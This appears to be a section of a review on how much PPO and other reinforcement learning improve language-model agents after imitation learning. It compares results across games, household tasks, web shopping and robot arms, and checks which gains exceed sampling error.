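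The case for reinforcement learning is in some ways stronger for agents. In TextWorld, the reward comes from the game's rules rather than from a model trained on the demonstrations, so it gives the learner new information. Checking whether the player holds the calendar is also much easier than finding the commands that lead to it. Swamy and colleagues set aside the classic argument about recovering from mistakes because a model that writes a single answer normally can't take back a token. But the argument does apply to agents, which can often issue another command after a bad one. Swamy and colleagues predict that online training will have a larger advantage on agent tasks, but they did not test this.

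### What remains unproved for PPO

None of these theorems covers PPO as developers use it, with a large transformer, an imperfect critic, clipped updates and a limited number of batches. The KL derivation identifies the best policy but doesn't guarantee that PPO will reach it. Foster and colleagues' efficient algorithms apply to a simplified model, roughly a network in which only the last layer is trained. They consider the extension to general networks perhaps the most important question they leave open.

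The lower bounds may also be too pessimistic about ordinary tasks, because they cover cases where nothing else in training helps the model find a good response. An agent that learns to unlock chests in easy games can use the same command in harder ones, so its chance of success on the hard games may rise before it wins one. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* cites supporting work on compositional reasoning. Long tasks can make the learning signal exponentially small, but training on a mixture of difficulties can let a model progress from easy tasks to hard ones.

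Coverage theory also offers little basis for predicting performance on new tasks. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) compares GRPO runs started from three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model: the base model, one fine-tuned on an expert's solutions, and one trained on written critiques. The expert warm start led to a higher training reward than the base model, but its performance on held-out tasks fell to the base model's level. The critique-trained version matched the base run's best held-out result after about 60 of 300 training steps. Both warm starts used the same tasks as the later reinforcement learning. The proposed explanation is that copying the expert taught the model patterns specific to those tasks, which GRPO then strengthened. PPO could plausibly do the same, although the study tested only one small model on one benchmark.

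Theory gives no way to calculate how much PPO will improve a particular imitation policy. The improvement depends on the model, the demonstrations, the reward and the quality of the critic, and developers can find out how large it is only by measuring performance before and after the PPO stage.

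## Before-and-after experiments in simulated tasks

Several groups have tested the same model after the imitation stage and again after PPO, on card games, puzzles, household chores and simulated robots. Changes in score on individual tasks range from small losses to gains of more than 80 percentage points.

Comparing scores before and after PPO can't separate the effect of PPO from the effect of extra training. A model trained on more demonstrations for the same computing time might also have improved, and most of these studies did not include such a control. The score before PPO also depends on how well the developers carried out the imitation stage, so a large gain can just mean that the imitation policy was poor.

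### Card games and household chores

In an early experiment of this kind, Zhai, Bai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, on four small games and a version of ALFWorld with pictures (*Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). In NumberLine, the model moves a number up or down until it matches a target. In EZPoints, it uses two cards to build a formula that equals 12, and in Points24, it uses four cards to make 24. The fourth game is blackjack.

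For the imitation stage, solver programs supplied 20,000 examples for NumberLine and 50,000 for each of the other games. ALFWorld had no solver, so OpenAI's GPT-4V played 1,000 episodes, which gave about 45,000 examples. PPO then started from each task's imitation policy and treated each whole reply as one action. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | After imitation | After PPO | Change |
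|---|---|---|---|
| NumberLine | 24.8 | 89.4 | +64.6 |
| EZPoints | 23.0 | 50.0 | +27.0 |
| Blackjack | 23.1 | 40.2 | +17.1 |
| Points24 | 2.6 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| **Average of the four games** | 18.4 | 45.5 | +27.1 |
| ALFWorld: pick and place | 39.2 | 47.4 | +8.2 |
| ALFWorld: examine in light | 0 | 14.7 | +14.7 |
| ALFWorld: clean and place | 14.4 | 10.4 | −4.0 |
| ALFWorld: heat and place | 11.1 | 14.4 | +3.3 |
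| ALFWorld: cool and place | 0 | 18.8 | +18.8 |
| ALFWorld: pick two and place | 28.6 | 18.0 | −10.6 |
| **ALFWorld, weighted by frequency** | 17.7 | 21.7 | +4.0 |

NumberLine accounts for about 60% of the average gain on the games, but its imitation policy was very weak. The numbers run from 0 to 5 and an episode allows ten moves. If starting points and targets are evenly spread, a player choosing moves at random would reach the target about 60% of the time, far more often than the imitation policy did. Zhai and colleagues also used PPO to train a much simpler network, without demonstrations or a language model. It scored 87.1% on NumberLine and 38.8% on blackjack, so the reward alone was almost enough to learn those two games. The simpler network scored zero on EZPoints, so the rise from 23% to 50% there is better evidence for the two-stage recipe.

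PPO did not make the model better at solving Points24, because the model often misread the cards or reasoned incorrectly. Its average reward still rose, from −13.52 to −11.84. The game subtracts a point for each illegal move, so PPO may have raised the reward by teaching the model to make fewer of them.

On ALFWorld, the imitation policy learned from GPT-4V, which succeeded in only 19.4% of episodes, and reached 17.7% itself. PPO raised the model's success rate slightly above GPT-4V's, but performance fell on two of the six types of chore. Zhai and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the variety of tasks and the larger set of possible actions. The PPO stage also lasted only 5,000 environment steps, with 1,024 steps per update, so the model received only about five updates.

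#### Reducing the weight of reasoning tokens

Each reply contained some reasoning followed by an action. PPO needs the probability of the reply to calculate its ratio, and the reasoning dominates that probability because it is much longer. In ALFWorld, the log-probabilities of the reasoning tokens added up to about −20.3 on average, against −0.4 for the action tokens. Zhai and colleagues therefore multiplied the reasoning part by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

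$$\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) = w \log \pi_\theta(\text{reasoning} \mid s_t) + \log \pi_\theta(\text{action} \mid s_t, \text{reasoning}).$$

Suppose an update raises the log-probability of the reasoning from −20.3 to −19.3 and leaves the probability of the action given that reasoning unchanged. If the reasoning's log-probability gets full weight, PPO's probability ratio becomes 2.72, far outside the usual clip range. With $w = 0.2$, the value used for ALFWorld, the ratio is 1.22. A weight near zero is also a problem because the reasoning then has little influence on training. On NumberLine, weights from 0.3 to 0.5 worked, while weights of 0.1 or less and 0.7 or more failed.

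Zhai and colleagues also repeated the experiment without reasoning. The average on the four games fell from 45.5% to 24.3%, and ALFWorld success fell from 21.7% to 16.3%. NumberLine fell from 89.4% to 26.9%, but blackjack barely changed. They removed reasoning from the demonstrations as well as from the PPO stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect on PPO.

#### Reporting the best point in training

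The scores after PPO are the peaks of the training curves, which inflates the gains. Zhai and colleagues averaged each curve over four training runs and measured success on 200 episodes per run. At a success rate near 20%, sampling episodes gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Even if the model did not improve, the best of five independent measurements would exceed its true success rate by about 1.6 points on average. This could explain a substantial part of the four-point gain on ALFWorld, but not the 27-point gain on the games.

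### Learning from small game-playing networks

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, found more consistent gains from PPO, starting from much stronger imitation policies. They first trained networks of roughly 10,000 parameters each to play six games: a slot-machine choice, FrozenLake, Sokoban, the number puzzle 2048, a small Rubik's Cube and a four-by-four Sudoku. These networks take only the game state as input and need so little compute that they can train on an ordinary processor. A program then converted their episodes into text, leaving the space for reasoning blank, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them. They then trained the language model with 200 steps of multi-turn PPO.

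The study also includes PPO without the imitation stage. The table gives average scores over ten versions of the games, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Language model | Before training | PPO only | Imitation only | Imitation, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
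| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1, 1 billion | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

Imitation raised the average by 0.50 to 0.58, and PPO then added 0.10 to 0.20. Starting PPO from the imitation policy worked far better than starting it from the untrained model, at least within 200 steps.

More than half of the 3-billion-parameter model's gain from PPO came from Sudoku, where its score rose from 0.29 to 0.97. The average gain on the other nine versions was only about 0.07. On the hardest Rubik's Cube setting, for example, the model scored 0.89 after imitation and 0.90 after PPO. Wang, Ma and colleagues give error ranges for the small networks but not for the language models, so differences this small might be noise.

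The researchers think that imitation taught the model the rules of Sudoku and that PPO then activated this knowledge. PPO without imitation reached only 0.06, which fits their explanation. The return of written reasoning may also have helped. The demonstrations had none, but the PPO stage required the model to write its thoughts before each move, and on Sudoku it began to analyse which numbers were missing. There was no comparison with a version of PPO that kept the reasoning blank, so it is hard to tell how much this contributed.

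PPO can also make up for poor demonstrations, though not on every task. In one test, the demonstrations came from a small network stopped after 10% of its training.

| | Sudoku | Hardest Rubik's Cube setting |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Language model after imitation | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Language model after PPO | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| After PPO, with a fully trained teacher | 0.97 | 0.90 |

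The teacher's quality made no real difference to the final Sudoku score, but it mattered a lot on the cube. In an image-based version of Sokoban, imitation alone scored 0.36, PPO alone 0.57, and the two together 0.95. PPO can therefore add a lot even when imitation alone does worse than PPO alone.

The runs also differed in compute. On the hardest cube setting, imitation took 1.6 GPU-hours and the PPO stage took 8 for a gain of 0.01. PPO from the untrained model took 24 GPU-hours and reached only 0.14. Wang, Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the long reasoning that the untrained model wrote during its attempts, while the imitation policy had learned from short replies.

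Another experiment applied PPO to five games in sequence, starting from a model trained on demonstrations from several games. The model's average score reached 0.91, and it still scored 0.89 on FrozenLake after the final round of training on Sudoku. The same sequence without imitation learning ended at 0.37.

### Robot policies and continued imitation

Instead of finishing imitation before PPO begins, developers can use both losses together. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning*, tested this on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm. They used Octo-small, a compact vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes images and instructions and outputs robot movements. Their training loss was

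$$L_t = k_t L_{\text{PPO}} + L_{\text{imitation}}, \qquad k_t = \tanh(t/40{,}000),$$

where $t$ is the training step. PPO has no weight at the start, while the critic is still unreliable. It has a weight of 0.76 after 40,000 steps and close to 1 after 120,000, out of 500,000 in total. The policy outputs four movements at a time, which Wang, Xiang and colleagues call an action chunk. The imitation data begin with ten expert demonstrations per task, and the trainer adds the robot's own successful episodes if they are no longer than the longest expert one.

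The combined method succeeded in 93% of episodes on average, compared with 70% for imitation learning from ten demonstrations and 89% for imitation learning from 100. Plain PPO averaged 24% and scored zero on five of the ten tasks. Wang, Xiang and colleagues describe this as collapse, but they don't state clearly whether plain PPO started from the imitation policy. If it didn't, the robot may have scored zero on some tasks because it never found a reward.

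The combined method's advantage over imitation on 100 demonstrations comes entirely from one task, reaching for a target, where it scored 93% and imitation scored 32%. On the other nine tasks, imitation did slightly better, averaging 95% against 93%. The combined method is still attractive when demonstrations are expensive, since it needed a tenth as many.

It also found faster solutions. The shortest 10% of its episodes took 42 steps on average, compared with 67 for imitation on ten demonstrations. The imitation policy moved the arm up and then down before pushing a window open, while the new policy went straight to the handle. Part of this speedup probably comes from the rule that only short episodes are added to the imitation data. On the pushing task, training with a fixed set of demonstrations helped only marginally, and outputting single movements instead of chunks cut success from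 77% to about 40%.

Continued supervision also helped in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another study of robot models. PPO that started from an imitation policy did better than plain PPO, but after a million steps it still trailed two variants that used supervision during PPO. It was weakest in tests that required different movements. The proposed explanation is that imitating the demonstrations closely had made the robot's actions harder to change by reward alone.

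The imitation stage may save time without raising the final score. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied PPO to a 7-billion-parameter robot model, with and without first training it on 140 demonstrations. The demonstrations roughly halved the number of environment steps needed, but both versions eventually reached similar rewards. In Wang, Ma and colleagues' games, by contrast, PPO alone remained far behind, though they stopped training after 200 steps. Liu and colleagues' model had already learned from a large set of robot demonstrations and received rewards for completing stages of the task, so it probably had enough early successes to learn from.

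### Small gains and abandoned PPO runs

In a 2025 student project for a Stanford course, PPO added almost nothing. The students trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 TextWorld cooking games and tested it on 500 others. Imitation raised the success rate from 0% to 37%. After preference training with DPO, the rate was 36%. Adding PPO after DPO left the success rate unchanged and raised the average score from 1.91 to 1.94 out of 4. PPO without imitation solved no games. A single course project with limited tuning is weak evidence about what PPO can do, but it shows that PPO doesn't always help much after imitation.

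In *Reflect-RL*, Zhou, Du and Li (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to explore file systems, drive a simulated taxi and do chores in ALFWorld. They tried PPO, but the reward kept dropping suddenly, so they used a plain policy gradient instead. On four ALFWorld tasks, imitation alone and reinforcement learning alone both scored 0%, while the two together reached 66%. Adding a second model that comments on each situation raised this to 74%.

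The combination did not help in every case. Without the second model, success at finding files two folders deep fell from 9% after imitation to 4% after reinforcement learning, and success at picking up a taxi passenger fell from 7% to 6%. With the second model, the success rates were 17% and 58%.

Zhou and colleagues mention their failed PPO runs only in an appendix. Other groups may have dropped PPO without reporting it, in which case published before-and-after results make the PPO stage look more reliable than it is.

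### Earlier results without PPO

Reinforcement learning can raise an agent's average reward without helping it complete more tasks. This happened in the original *WebShop* experiments (2022), which used a policy gradient with a learned value estimate. After imitation learning, the agent scored 59.9 out of 100 and fully satisfied 29.1% of requests. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 62.4, but the success rate was 28.7%. With 500 test requests, a change of 0.4 percentage points is well within chance.

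The reward gives partial credit for each requested attribute and option, such as size or colour, and for meeting the price limit. Suppose a request names two attributes, one option and a maximum price. An agent that buys the right type of product and meets every requirement except the option earns 3/4 of the reward without completing the task. Training moved the agent towards such purchases. It raised the scores for attributes, product type and price, but lowered the score for options from 45.2 to 38.9 and shortened the average episode from 9.4 steps to 4.8. In a test on Amazon's real website, the overall score rose from 61.5 to 65.9 while success went from 27% to 25%, though the test covered only 100 requests.

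Micheli and Fleuret (2021), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers*, had used an even simpler method on the text version of ALFWorld. They trained a 345-million-parameter model on 42 demonstrations, then repeatedly fine-tuned it on its own successful episodes. Its success rate on new tasks rose from 40% to 60%. But a model trained on all 3,553 available demonstrations reached 95% by imitation alone.

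*SAPO* (2026) lists PPO at 93.0% on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 95.8% with a 7-billion-parameter one. These scores are far above the 21.7% that Zhai and colleagues got with images, but roughly equal to what imitation achieved in 2021 with a much smaller model and plenty of demonstrations. *PlanPO* (2026) lists PPO at only 54.4%, so PPO's results on ALFWorld vary widely with the model and set-up.

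Measuring how much PPO adds requires the model's score both before and after PPO. Many recent papers instead compare algorithms with each other. *T²PO* (2026), for example, starts all of its baselines, including PPO and GRPO, from a model already fine-tuned by rejection sampling. This is a fair way to rank the algorithms, but it does not measure their gain over the starting model.

### Comparing PPO with more imitation

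The table below shows the main gains in per cent. The last column gives the proportion by which further training narrowed the gap between the imitation score and a perfect score.

| Study and task | Training after imitation | Imitation score | Later score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues, four games | PPO | 18.4 | 45.5 | 33% |
| Zhai and colleagues, ALFWorld with images | PPO | 17.7 | 21.7 | 5% |
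| Wang, Ma and colleagues, games, 3-billion-parameter model | PPO | 73 | 86 | 48% |
| Wang, Xiang and colleagues, robot arm | PPO with continued imitation | 70 | 93 | 77% |
| Zhou and colleagues, four ALFWorld tasks | Policy gradient | 0 | 66 | 66% |
| *WebShop*, success rate | Policy gradient | 29.1 | 28.7 | −1% |
| Micheli and Fleuret, new ALFWorld tasks | Fine-tuning on own successes | 40 | 60 | 33% |

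Only the robot study and Micheli and Fleuret's also show the effect of more demonstrations. The robot policy reached 89% with the larger set, close to the combined method, and Micheli and Fleuret's model reached 95%, far above its score after reinforcement learning. Wang and Ammanabrolu address the tradeoff more directly by dividing a fixed budget between demonstrations and reinforcement learning.

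*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) instead compares PPO with further imitation learning, using equal computation for each. Both copies started from the same 11-billion-parameter vision-language model, which had already gone through an imitation stage. The tasks were navigation through city streets and a card game like Points24, in which a checker comments on each answer and the model can try again. The evaluation tasks differed from the training tasks in details such as the value of the face cards or the words for directions.

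| Change at test time | Shared starting point | After PPO | After more imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| New direction words, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| New direction words, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| New card colour, images | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| New cities, images | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

The figures are percentages. Those for new direction words measure accuracy at each step, not completed routes. PPO improved performance in all six tests and further imitation reduced it in all six, so extra computation alone can't explain the gains. This comparison is the clearest evidence in this group that PPO itself makes a difference.

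The gap between the last two columns overstates PPO's practical value, because a developer who saw imitation making the model worse would stop and keep the earlier checkpoint. The fairer comparison is with the shared starting point, over which PPO gained only 3 to 3.5 percentage points on new card values but 61 points in new cities. The control also gave both methods equal computation but not equal information, since PPO received feedback on fresh attempts while imitation continued to use demonstrations that followed a single rule.

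Much of PPO's benefit on the card game depended on letting the model revise its answers. With the same total computation, PPO improved performance on new card values by 0.5 percentage points when the model had one attempt and by 6 points when it had ten. On the text version of the game, every PPO run without an imitation stage failed because the base model wrote long, unstructured replies from which the checker could not extract an answer. PPO also failed to restore performance on new card values when it started from a checkpoint that had been trained on the demonstrations for too long.

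## Experiments that vary the number of demonstrations

Wang and Ammanabrolu tested how best to divide a fixed budget between demonstrations and PPO training. Other groups varied the length of the imitation stage or the source of the demonstrations, often with GRPO rather than PPO.

### A fixed budget in TextWorld

Wang and Ammanabrolu gave each run a budget of 1,000 units. Each demonstration used ten units and each practice episode used one. TextWorld supplies solutions automatically, but the ten units represent the effort people would need to write a demonstration for a real task. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on easy games with two rooms, three objects and a four-step solution. They tested it on new games of the same kind and on harder ones with four rooms, six objects and an eight-step solution.

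| Demonstrations | PPO episodes | Easy games, imitation only | Easy games, after PPO | Harder games, imitation only | Harder games, after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.54 | – | 0.11 |
| 20 | 800 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 600 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 60 | 400 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 80 | 200 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.95 | – | 0.55 | – |
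| 0 | 5,000 | – | 0.88 | – | 0.12 |

The last row comes from a separate experiment that went over the budget. Before any training, the model won 17% of the easy games and 1% of the harder ones.

Wang and Ammanabrolu recommend 60 demonstrations followed by 400 episodes of PPO, which had the highest success rate on the harder games, 59%. They describe the 55% from 100 demonstrations as poor generalisation, but a four-point gap is too small to support that description. On the easy games, imitation alone was ten points ahead of the mix.

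An "episode" in this budget seems to mean a game, which the model could play many times. The PPO stage made 100 passes over its games, while the imitation stage made one pass over the demonstrations. If the model played each game once per pass, the 400 episodes in the recommended mix came to about 40,000 attempts. The budget therefore counts the games and solutions someone has to supply. It leaves out computation, and PPO would compare much less favorably if that were included.

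### Which differences exceed sampling error

Wang and Ammanabrolu test their TextWorld agents on 100 games. If two models have success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ games each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance. The next table shows the effect of PPO in percentage points.

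| Demonstrations before PPO | Change on easy games | Standard error | Change on harder games | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +3 | 6.9 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 40 | −3 | 6.2 | −7 | 7.0 |
| 60 | +14 | 5.8 | +6 | 7.0 |
| 80 | +1 | 3.2 | +6 | 6.6 |

Only the 14-point gain is larger than two standard errors, and even that could be due to chance. If PPO had no effect, eight independent comparisons would still have a 34% chance of producing at least one result that passes a 5% significance test. Averaged over the four mixes, PPO added 3.8 points on the easy games (standard error 2.9) and 1.3 points on the harder games (standard error 3.2).

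On easy games, 100 demonstrations beat the recommended mix by ten points. This lead is 2.4 standard errors, so it is about as well supported as PPO's best gain. On the harder games, the recommended mix leads by four points, which is only 0.6 standard errors.

The formula accounts only for chance in which games are in the test. Training runs also vary, and the results on the harder games suggest that they vary a lot. On those games, imitation scored 0.53 with 60 demonstrations, 0.29 with 80 and 0.55 with 100. The rise from 0.29 to 0.55 is 3.9 standard errors, but it is hard to see why training on 80 demonstrations would work less well than training on 60. The particular demonstrations or their order probably caused the difference. The table has no repeated runs, so it can't show which mix is best. Comparisons within a row are more reliable because both scores come from the same imitation policy,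 although the PPO stage also varies between runs.

### What the demonstrations save

The saving over PPO alone is much clearer. The recommended mix reached 0.85 on the easy games with 400 practice games, while PPO alone needed 5,000 to reach 0.88. At the assumed prices, the mix costs a fifth as much. It also scored 0.59 on the harder games, against 0.12 for PPO alone. PPO alone matched that 0.59 only when it trained on 5,000 of the harder games.

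Most of this saving comes from the demonstrations. Training on 80 demonstrations without PPO used 800 units and reached 0.94 on the easy games. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that reinforcement learning is essential for robustness, but in their table 40 demonstrations of easy games raised success on the harder games to 0.51, while 5,000 easy games of PPO raised it only to 0.12.

The best use of a budget also depends on the price of a demonstration. If one demonstration costs as much as $c$ practice games, 100 demonstrations cost $100c$ and the recommended mix costs $60c + 400$. The two are equal at $c = 10$, the ratio in the experiment. At $c = 50$, the mix costs as much as 3,400 games and the 100 demonstrations cost as much as 5,000, so a developer might reasonably choose the mix and accept a lower score on easy games. The mix is cheaper than 5,000 games of PPO alone until $c$ reaches about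 77.

### Demonstrations from a different environment

Wang and Ammanabrolu also trained a model on 3,553 ALFWorld demonstrations and then started PPO in TextWorld, and they tried swapping the two environments. Performance collapsed rapidly in both cases. They give no success rates, but PPO without any demonstrations worked in TextWorld, so training first on demonstrations from a different environment can be worse than using none.

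The result is surprising because ALFWorld is built on TextWorld and presents its tasks in a similar format. But an ALFWorld agent moves by naming an object ("go to microwave 1"), while a TextWorld agent names a direction ("go south"). Wang and Ammanabrolu think behaviour learned in one environment conflicted with the rules of the other and destabilised PPO.

The number of demonstrations may also have contributed, since the ALFWorld set was more than 35 times as large as the largest TextWorld set in the budget experiment. A control with a few dozen ALFWorld demonstrations would help separate the two explanations.

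### Too little imitation

An imitation stage can be too short to help. In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sudoku solutions and saved it after 21%, 43%, 64%, 86% and 100% of the imitation steps. They started a separate GRPO run from each saved version, with a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. In the run that started from the 21% version, the reward stayed at zero throughout.

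The amount of imitation training needed before GRPO could improve the model depended on whether the model saw the current board. Yuan and Xie compared a model that did with one that saw only the starting board and a list of its moves, and had to work out the current board from them. When GRPO started from a checkpoint taken after 43% of the imitation steps, it improved the current-board model, but the move-list model's reward stayed at zero. Even after the full imitation stage, the move-list model never reached the reward that the current-board model had reached from the 43% checkpoint.

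Their main experiments suggest that a little early success may be enough. The figures below are percentages for the 3-billion-parameter model, which wrote its next move without any reasoning.

| Puzzle and what the model reads | Success per attempt after warm start | Puzzles solved at least once in 128 attempts | Success per attempt after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, starting board and moves | 0.3 | 23 | 0.0 |
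| Sudoku, current board | 20.0 | 99 | 86.0 |
| Sokoban, starting board and moves | 0.5 | 37 | 1.0 |
| Sokoban, current board | 0.2 | 14 | 89.7 |

In Sokoban, GRPO raised one model's success rate from 0.2% to 89.7%, while another model that started slightly higher barely improved. The second model had also solved more puzzles at least once before training, a count that coverage theory would treat as a better predictor of improvement. This count may still be useful for comparing two checkpoints of the same agent, but it did not predict improvement across different inputs.

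Language-model agents usually receive a history that includes both their actions and the environment's observations. With that input, the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 0.6% to 43.6% on Sokoban and from 22.4% to 83.0% on Sudoku.

More imitation can also succeed where GRPO fails. Yuan and Xie trained models to solve Sudoku puzzles, using either supervised training alone or a brief warm start followed by GRPO. The model that saw only the starting board and its moves solved 48.0% of puzzles after supervised training alone and 0.0% after the warm start and GRPO. GRPO did better when the model saw the current board, reaching 86.0% after the warm start, compared with 51.3% for supervised training alone.

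*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also found a threshold, on compositional reasoning tasks. It started reinforcement learning from four checkpoints between 1,000 and 4,000 imitation steps. Performance after reinforcement learning rose sharply once the imitation loss had fallen to about 0.16, at 2,000 steps, although the imitation policy's own scores had improved only moderately by then.

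### Agents that already earn some rewards

Reinforcement learning can work without a warm start if the base model already completes some tasks, but it may improve only the easier ones. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use live websites. They warm-started it by imitation on 412 successful episodes from a 235-billion-parameter model, then trained it with multi-turn GRPO. Average success on three benchmarks rose from 39.3% to 52.0% after imitation and to 68.4% after GRPO.

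The group repeated GRPO from the base model and compared the two runs on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites. On the hard tasks, GRPO added 22.3 percentage points after the warm start and only 2.3 points without it. The base model could complete 32% of the benchmark's tasks before training, so it had rewards to learn from, but most of its gains came on easy and medium tasks. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from tasks it never completes, and PPO has much the same problem.

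Both runs eventually reached similar training rewards, but the warm-started run stayed about ten percentage points ahead in testing. A developer who watched only the training reward would have concluded that the demonstrations made no difference.

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to search an encyclopaedia, store facts from the results and answer questions. The model reached comparable accuracy with and without a warm start on demonstrations. Without one, it occasionally began to write garbled commands that the software couldn't execute, which never happened after a warm start.

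The difference between the two studies may be due to how capable the base models were. The search agent answered 34.9% of questions correctly before any training and 51.2% after GRPO. It mainly needed to learn a new command format and use it reliably. The hard web tasks also required long sequences of actions that the base model rarely completed.

### Which demonstrations to copy

A more capable demonstrator does not always provide a better warm start. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, copying an expert raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success on held-out tasks from 47.8% to 53.3%. The tasks came from τ²-Bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers of an airline and a shop. During the GRPO stage that followed, copying gave the model a higher training reward but no lasting advantage over the base model on held-out tasks.

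The alternative warm start used the smaller model's own attempts. An expert model with access to the reference solutions marked each wrong turn, explained the mistake and gave a better action. Developers then trained the smaller model to write both the explanation and the correction. This raised the success rate to 60.3% before GRPO, and after GRPO the model was about five percentage points ahead of both other runs. The method resembles DAgger because the expert comments on situations the learner itself reaches.

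Imitating the expert worked much less well on WebShop. The expert completed 53.1% of requests, and the three smaller models completed between 24.3% and 43.1% before training. After imitation, all three fell to between 15.0% and 19.1%. They kept searching for products until they ran out of turns, without buying anything. The developers think the models learned how the expert explored but not when it stopped. No one ran GRPO from these models, but they would have been poor starting points because an agent that never buys anything never earns a reward.

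Yang and colleagues also tested a larger set of demonstrations. A model trained on about 1,900 episodes started GRPO relatively strong, but it soon stopped improving and finished below the model trained on 412 episodes. All the warm starts still beat the base model. Yang and colleagues suspect that heavier imitation made the policy harder to change. However, the larger set was also less carefully selected, so the comparison can't separate the effect of quantity from that of quality. For the smaller set, they had kept the shortest successful episode for each task and limited the number of tasks from any one website.

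### Over-trained imitation policies

Several studies instead varied the number of passes over the same demonstrations, called epochs. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained agents to navigate between screens and started reinforcement learning after one to five epochs. The agent trained for one epoch began with the lowest reward but learned faster and settled at the highest. *SignalReasoner* (2026) found a similar pattern on mathematics problems in signal processing. A 3-billion-parameter model was noticeably less accurate after reinforcement learning when it started from the last imitation checkpoint rather than an earlier one.

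The usual explanation is that repeated imitation concentrates the model's probability on a few answers, which leaves reinforcement learning with less variety to explore. Suppose the best command in some situation has a 5% probability after light imitation. In 256 attempts, the model would try it about 13 times. If further imitation lowers the probability to 0.1%, there is a 77% chance that the model will never try it in 256 attempts. This reasoning applies to PPO as much as to GRPO.

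*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to use tools while reasoning, starting reinforcement learning after 1, 8 and 16 epochs of imitation learning. Both too little and too much imitation caused problems, as the runs that started after 1 and 16 epochs eventually collapsed. Before reinforcement learning, the 16-epoch model had scored higher than the 8-epoch model on a single attempt, so its score did not predict the collapse.

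The software that generates attempts and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and this mismatch was about five times larger for the 16-epoch model than for the 8-epoch model. PPO uses these probabilities to compute its ratio, so the mismatch could plausibly cause problems there too.

Developers can also limit how strongly the imitation stage changes the model. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, applied PPO's clip to imitation. Training stops raising a demonstrated token's probability once it is more than 28% above its value in a recent copy of the model. They compared this method with ordinary imitation on single-turn mathematics problems, then trained further with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The figures are average percentages on six benchmarks.

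| Model and imitation method | Before DAPO | After DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters, ordinary | 48.0 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters, clipped | 47.0 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, ordinary | 36.8 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, clipped | 35.9 | 41.8 |

Clipped imitation was worse before reinforcement learning and better after it. The differences were only about one percentage point, but they were in the same direction for both models.

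### Does a high imitation score predict the final score?

These reversals suggest that developers shouldn't choose a starting point by its imitation score alone. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reached the same conclusion on mathematics benchmarks. Before reinforcement learning, models trained on fewer examples for more epochs were more accurate than models trained on more varied examples without repetition. But high scores did not reliably predict later gains, partly because they can reflect simple or very similar training examples. An October 2026 survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, similarly reports that long training helps when imitation is the only stage, but that an early checkpoint can be a better start for reinforcement learning.

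However, in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model reached its best final score, 79.8, when reinforcement learning started from an imitation checkpoint that already scored 78.6. Reinforcement learning began only after the loss on held-out demonstrations was stable. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* likewise found no harm from imitation well beyond the threshold.

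Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the final score with the gain. The 14-billion-parameter model had the best final score, but reinforcement learning added only 1.2 points to that checkpoint. A weaker imitation policy can gain much more and still end with a lower score. Repetition may explain some of the remaining disagreement, since several passes over a small, uniform set could reduce variety more than one pass over a large, varied set. It can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues used three epochs for both their larger and smaller demonstration sets.

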